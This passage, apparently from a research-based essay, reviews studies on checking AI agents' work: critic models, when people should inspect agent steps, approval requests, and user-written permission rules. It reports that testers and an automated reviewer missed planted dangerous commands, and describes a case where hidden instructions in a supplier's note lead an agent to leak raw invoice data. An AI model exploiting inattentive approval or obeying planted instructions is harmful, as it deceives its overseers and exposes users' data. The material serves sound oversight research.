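A verifier can test an agent's work as well as read the record of it. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell University and Alibaba, gave a separate model, which they call a critic, access to the computer where a coding agent had worked. The critic could run the finished program but not change it. In one version, its instructions describe every claim as "the agent's hypothesis" and tell it to try to prove the claim false. If the agent said that the program handles negative numbers, for example, the critic would have reason to enter one and see whether the program fails.

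When left alone, the agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before they edited again or finished. The researchers tried 17 ways to increase checking, with seven coding models and two sets of programming tasks. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to an agent with no added checking.

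| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to test the work | +3.3 | +3.9 | 0.94 to 1.08 times |
| Request to recheck before finishing, sent early if time is short | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 to 1.20 times |
| Message that the work has failed a check (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

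The system automatically sent agents a message that their work had failed, whether or not anything was wrong. The message made them work longer but didn't indicate what to look for. The critic could give them a specific failure. In a repeat of the task about dates in log entries, the critic tried an entry with the date before the internet address and found that the pattern missed it. The agent corrected the pattern and passed.

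In another task, an agent translated an old banking program into Python, and the translation passed all the agent's own tests. The critic tried a withdrawal larger than the balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original program left out, and the extra character broke the file's format. The agent hadn't tried that case, so nobody reading its summary would have found the error.

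In three of four comparisons, a critic that worked from the task alone produced larger average gains than one that started from the agent's claims. Claims may direct the critic towards things the agent had already considered, but the study didn't test this explanation. Showing the critic the agent's full record of reasoning and actions didn't consistently help, and it made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive.

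These results measure how many tasks the agents solved after receiving criticism. They don't show how often the critic approved incorrect work, which a user would need to know before relying on its approval.

### What people could hand over

The case for handing routine checks to software is that it can compare every figure with every screenshot, work that people often skip or do badly. The Porsche search suggests that a verifier can catch errors that careful, paid reviewers miss. A verifier could also improve the displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested by basing the green check marks on the screenshots instead of the agent's own account.

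Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 60 right. At the rates from the in-house labels, the Universal Verifier would accept 41 of the right results and probably none of the wrong ones, so a person would have to inspect the other 59. At the rates from the independent Browserbase labels, the verifier would accept 23 right results and two wrong ones, leaving 75 to inspect. Whether it is worth accepting two wrong results to skip 25 inspections depends on the task.

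Both sets of labels come from runs by Fara-7B. A stronger agent will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain may be harder for a verifier to find. Verifiers are improving too, and none of these studies shows whether agents or verifiers will improve faster.

### Errors that the agent and the verifier share

The strongest objection is that the verifier may make the same assumption as the agent. In the aquarium request, a rubric would probably cover the price of the passes, the price of daily tickets, the four visits and the subtraction, but not residency, because the request doesn't mention it. The Universal Verifier's rule against phantom criteria prevents unfair failures in the Spotify task, but here it discourages a model from adding residency and so could leave out the most important question.

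Both systems have some protection against this. The Universal Verifier's list of errors includes ambiguous and underspecified tasks. The critic's instructions warn of a "shared mistake" and tell it to withhold approval if the agent may have misread an ambiguous requirement. But whatever made the agent miss the ambiguity may make the verifier miss it too.

A verifier that shares an agent's assumptions can miss many more of its errors. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and a verifier misses 20% of those errors at random. Then 2% of all tasks end with an unnoticed error. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from assumptions that the verifier always shares. Those errors, which affect 5% of tasks, all go unnoticed. The verifier also misses a fifth of the other errors, which adds another 1% of tasks, so the total triples to 6%.

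Adding a second verifier of the same kind hardly helps. With the shared assumptions, it would reduce the 6% only to 5.2%, whereas if its misses were independent, it would reduce the 2% to 0.4%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, using four critics instead of one did raise the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points. But all four used the same model, and the study can't show which errors none of them could detect.

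Using a critic from a different developer might help, but the evidence is unclear. The critic in that study was Qwen3.7-Plus, and one of the seven coding agents used Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model in the same family. If related models tend to miss the same errors, the critic should have helped this agent least. Instead, this agent gained the most of the seven on Terminal-Bench, an average of about 15 percentage points, though it gained the second least on SWE-bench, only about one point. The models also had different amounts of room to improve, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

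Fresh evidence may be a better source of independence. A verifier that reads only the agent's screenshots depends on where the agent looked. One that opens the aquarium's website itself could find the residency box, though it could still leave the box unticked, as the agent did.

Fresh evidence can't supply criteria that exist only in the user's head. The Universal Verifier substitutes the criteria of a "reasonable user", who, for example, doesn't mind which website the agent uses to book a restaurant table. Most people probably don't mind, but someone with a voucher for one of the sites does. Rosset and colleagues also ask whether an answer about where NeurIPS 2025 took place could omit its second venue, in Mexico City. That depends on whether the user was planning to go there.

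A verifier also cannot apply criteria that people form only when they see the result. It would have approved the early train to Leeds, because nothing in the request ruled it out.

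## When should a person check, and how often?

Even with a verifier's help, users have to decide whether to check after every step, at a few chosen points or only at the end. Checking every step catches a mistake before the agent builds on it, but it can take as long as doing the task by hand. Checking only at the end requires just one review, but the agent may have to redo most of the run if it made a mistake early.

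Most agents leave the user to check their work at the end. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents and found that they usually ran from start to finish and stopped for the user only when they couldn't continue, for example because they needed a password.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people reviewed agents' work, checking every step of their first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of them disliked checking only at the end. Participants didn't like the idea of checking everything either, and one said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself."

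Most people repaired wrong results in the same way. They first checked whether the final screenshot matched what they expected. If it didn't, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent what to change and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. All 40 attempts reached the screenshot check, 35 reached the search for the mistake and 33 reached the correction.

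There were a few exceptions. Two people who knew the video game Overcooked well skipped to the moments where they expected trouble. In two document tasks, participants downloaded the file and fixed a small error themselves, which was quicker than asking the agent to fix it.

### A formula for choosing the next check

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for deciding when to check. The formula uses the probability that the agent gets each step right and four amounts of time: *C* to confirm a result, *D* to inspect one step while looking for an error, *F* to tell the agent how to fix the error and *R* for the agent to redo one step. These times can differ between steps, but using a single value for each keeps the formula short.

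Suppose the user has checked everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected cost of finishing the task correctly is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the lowest expected cost of finishing once the user has verified the work up to step *j*, and it is zero after the last step.

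The user always spends *C* on the confirmation. If every step since the last check is right, they continue from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, they inspect each step up to *m*, correct the agent and wait while it redoes steps *m* to *j*. The agent may fail again, so they then continue from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right.

The chance of no error is the product of the success probabilities of the steps between the two checks. The chance that the first error is at step *m* is the product of the success probabilities of the steps before *m*, multiplied by the chance that *m* fails.

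A program chooses the checks by working backwards from the end of the task. At each point it calculates *T* for every possible next check and keeps the one with the lowest *T*. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the program can recalculate the schedule for the remaining steps.

### Two steps, worked through

A two-step task is enough to show the trade-off. Let *C*, *D* and *R* each equal 1. We can leave out the correction time *F* because it adds the same expected amount wherever the checks fall. The time for the agent's first attempt is not in the formula because it doesn't depend on the checks either.

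With an 85% chance of success per step, start with a single step that the user checks as soon as it is done. Call its expected cost *S*. The user confirms once, and 15% of the time they also inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it and face the same cost again:

*S* = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *S*), so *S* = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 = 1.53

Checking after each of the two steps costs twice as much, or 3.06.

Now let *E* be the cost of checking only at the end. If step 1 was wrong, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and they start again. If only step 2 was wrong, the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and only step 2 remains to be checked:

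*E* = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

Moving the *E* terms to one side gives 0.85 × *E* = 2.03, so *E* = 2.39. Checking only at the end is cheaper.

When each step has a 50% chance of success, the order reverses, and checking after each step has the lower expected cost. One step costs *S* = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + *S*) = 4, so the two steps cost 8. Checking only at the end costs *E* = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *E*) + 0.25 × (3 + 4) = 8.5.

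| Chance of success per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.06 | 1.08 |
| 85% | 3.06 | 2.39 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.50 |

The break-even point of 61.8% applies only when all the actions involved take the same time. If the agent takes ten units to redo a step instead of one, checking each step takes less time even at 85% (6.24 units against 7.15). A slow agent therefore justifies more checks than a fast one with the same error rate.

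Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. All costs are again 1. By the formula, the best schedule is to check after step 2 and after step 5, at an expected cost of 7.51. The first check follows the two steps most likely to fail, before the agent builds three more on them. Checking every step would cost 8.96, and checking only at the end would cost 9.68. The paper's description of the schedule is easy to misread as adding a check after step 3, which would raise the cost to about 8.

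By the formula, a person should check a 16-step image-editing task after nearly every step if the agent succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only once, at the end, if it succeeds 99% of the time. The length of the task also matters, because even at 99% per step, only about 13% of 200-step runs would be free of errors.

### A test with planted errors

Zhou and colleagues then compared the formula's schedule with checking only at the end. Forty-eight people from a university supervised simulated agents that shopped for a list of items, edited images or played Overcooked. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and planted the errors, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Each person did every type of task with both schedules.

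With intermediate checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. By then, the user had already stopped to confirm several correct stages.

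Most of the time saved was time spent waiting for the agent. The agent's work took up 78% of an average task, while confirming and diagnosing together took the user less than a minute. Intermediate checks cut diagnosis time by 17%, or roughly four seconds, but increased the time spent confirming. So at least 30 of the 36 seconds saved must have come from the agent having less to redo. That matters to someone who is watching and waiting, but less to someone who does other work while the agent runs and now has to come back several times.

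The main comparison also used only runs with an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks can only add time to those runs. But the planted errors were spread fairly evenly over each task, while a real agent's first error is more likely to come early, when checks save the most time. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.54%.

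The experiment didn't test checking every step or a simpler schedule, such as checking halfway. In a computer simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checkpoints placed at random. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy, which had about the same number of checks. When steps are equally reliable, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than placing them exactly.

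### When the answer is unclear or the error goes unseen

The formula works only when a step is clearly right or wrong. In the early study, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and participants found it hard to tell whether that was a mistake. A step like this has no single success rate, because two users could judge it differently.

The formula also works only if the user's criteria stay the same. When the user in the hotel example raises the price limit after seeing the recommendations, the agent has to reopen a search that the formula counts as finished. An early look at the list might have prompted the same change before the agent opened a dozen hotel pages. The formula counts only errors, so it leaves out this benefit and probably undervalues early checks when a request is vague.

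Errors that people miss are a more serious problem. In the two-step task with an 85% chance of success per step, about 28% of first attempts contain an error. If the user misses half of these, 14% of runs end with a wrong answer at the first check. Measured by time alone, those runs look like successes because nobody spends time diagnosing or repairing the error. A schedule that makes people check carelessly could therefore appear fastest.

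A missed error can also affect later checks. Once the user confirms a step, the formula treats that step and all earlier ones as correct. If the user wrongly confirms step 3, a search for the cause of a later problem starts at step 4 and misses the error.

The success rates are usually unknown. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate as the user accepts or corrects steps. But any error the user misses then counts as a success. Suppose the system starts with 17 successes in 20 steps, and the resulting estimate of 85% is the agent's true success rate. In the next 80 steps, the agent makes 12 mistakes and the user notices six. The system has now recorded 91 successes in 100 steps, so it raises its estimate to 91% and schedules fewer checks, although the agent hasn't improved.

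### Actions that can't be undone

Time is the wrong measure for some steps, because an agent can redo a search in seconds but can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. The formula can also place its only check at the end of a reliable run, after the agent has sent the email or made the payment. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and propose that future work explore compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

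The rule for when an agent should ask a question, *p* × *L* > *c*, suits such actions better, because *L* can include any kind of harm. Here the rule also needs *d*, the chance that the user would notice a mistake if asked. The agent should stop and ask when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, the cost of the interruption. Suppose it is about to pay a non-refundable deposit of $900, there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and the user would notice half the time. Asking prevents $4.50 of harm on average. If the user values their time at $1 a minute and the check takes 30 seconds, the interruption costs 50 cents, so the agent should ask.

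If users approve such requests without reading them, *d* is close to zero and, by the same rule, the check prevents almost nothing, however great the harm. It is then safer to limit what the agent can do, or to delay its actions so that the user can cancel them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks altogether.

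Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check each one properly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, according to Claude's classifications. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so an agent that handles email or purchases will probably take irreversible actions more often.

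### What people do with approval requests

Many coding agents have frequently asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

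An attentive person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and 5% when it appeared after at least 50 other requests.

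Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same test, and it has an interest in showing that its product works. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6%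 of dangerous commands, so more careful users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

People give a more favourable account of their own checking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

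About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges. This is close to a rule based on harm, but it works only if people can tell from the request what harm could result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

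People who switch off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used the agent 750 times. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users could also be interrupting more because their tasks are harder, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they missed.

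### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid repeated permission requests by deciding once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

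One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
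| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

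Some of these approvals were probably sensible. The assistant asked 31 people with their own rules whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed. Many users would welcome that call. But the rules also led the assistant to ask about 56 unrequested actions that the same person had marked "never" before the task, and people approved 24 of them.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt protected by the rules, or found the remaining requests more reasonable because they had asked to see them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable. The participants also had nothing real at stake, and the four categories were broad. "Never" would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without stopping any necessary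 work, but the participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules.

The rules might save more time over a longer period. They took about half a minute to write, and answering the remaining requests took about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for the group that approved everything. A user would recover the setup time on the first day and save around 45 seconds on each similar day after. The user would save much more by choosing "allow" or "never" more often, but a broad rule can let through something harmful or block something the user needs.

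### What a careful check costs

A request for approval can fully describe the agent's next action but leave out the earlier steps that make it forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

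In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on approval requests shown in four formats. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of these violations and took a median of 16 seconds. With the original instructions, a full log of events and the exact action, they approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. The fourth format contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. With that format, people approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds.

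Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The better-informed people also approved a smaller share of legitimate actions, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

Whether the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. If one request in 100 is unsafe, showing the consequences for all 100 takes about 28 more minutes and prevents 0.31 unsafe approvals on average. Preventing one unsafe approval therefore takes about an hour and a half and leads to around 19 wrongly refused actions. If one request in five is unsafe, preventing one takes less than five minutes and leads to about one wrongly refused action. These figures treat the median times as averages and assume that people stay as attentive when unsafe requests are rare, which Anthropic's test gives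 good reason to doubt.

This favours filtering requests before they reach the user. In Yan's experiment, seven of the ten requests left after the model's review concerned actions the user had not asked for, up from seven of 18 before it. People who saw the shorter list still approved 46% of those actions. But they were reading one-line descriptions, and with only ten requests to answer, they would have had time to read fuller ones.
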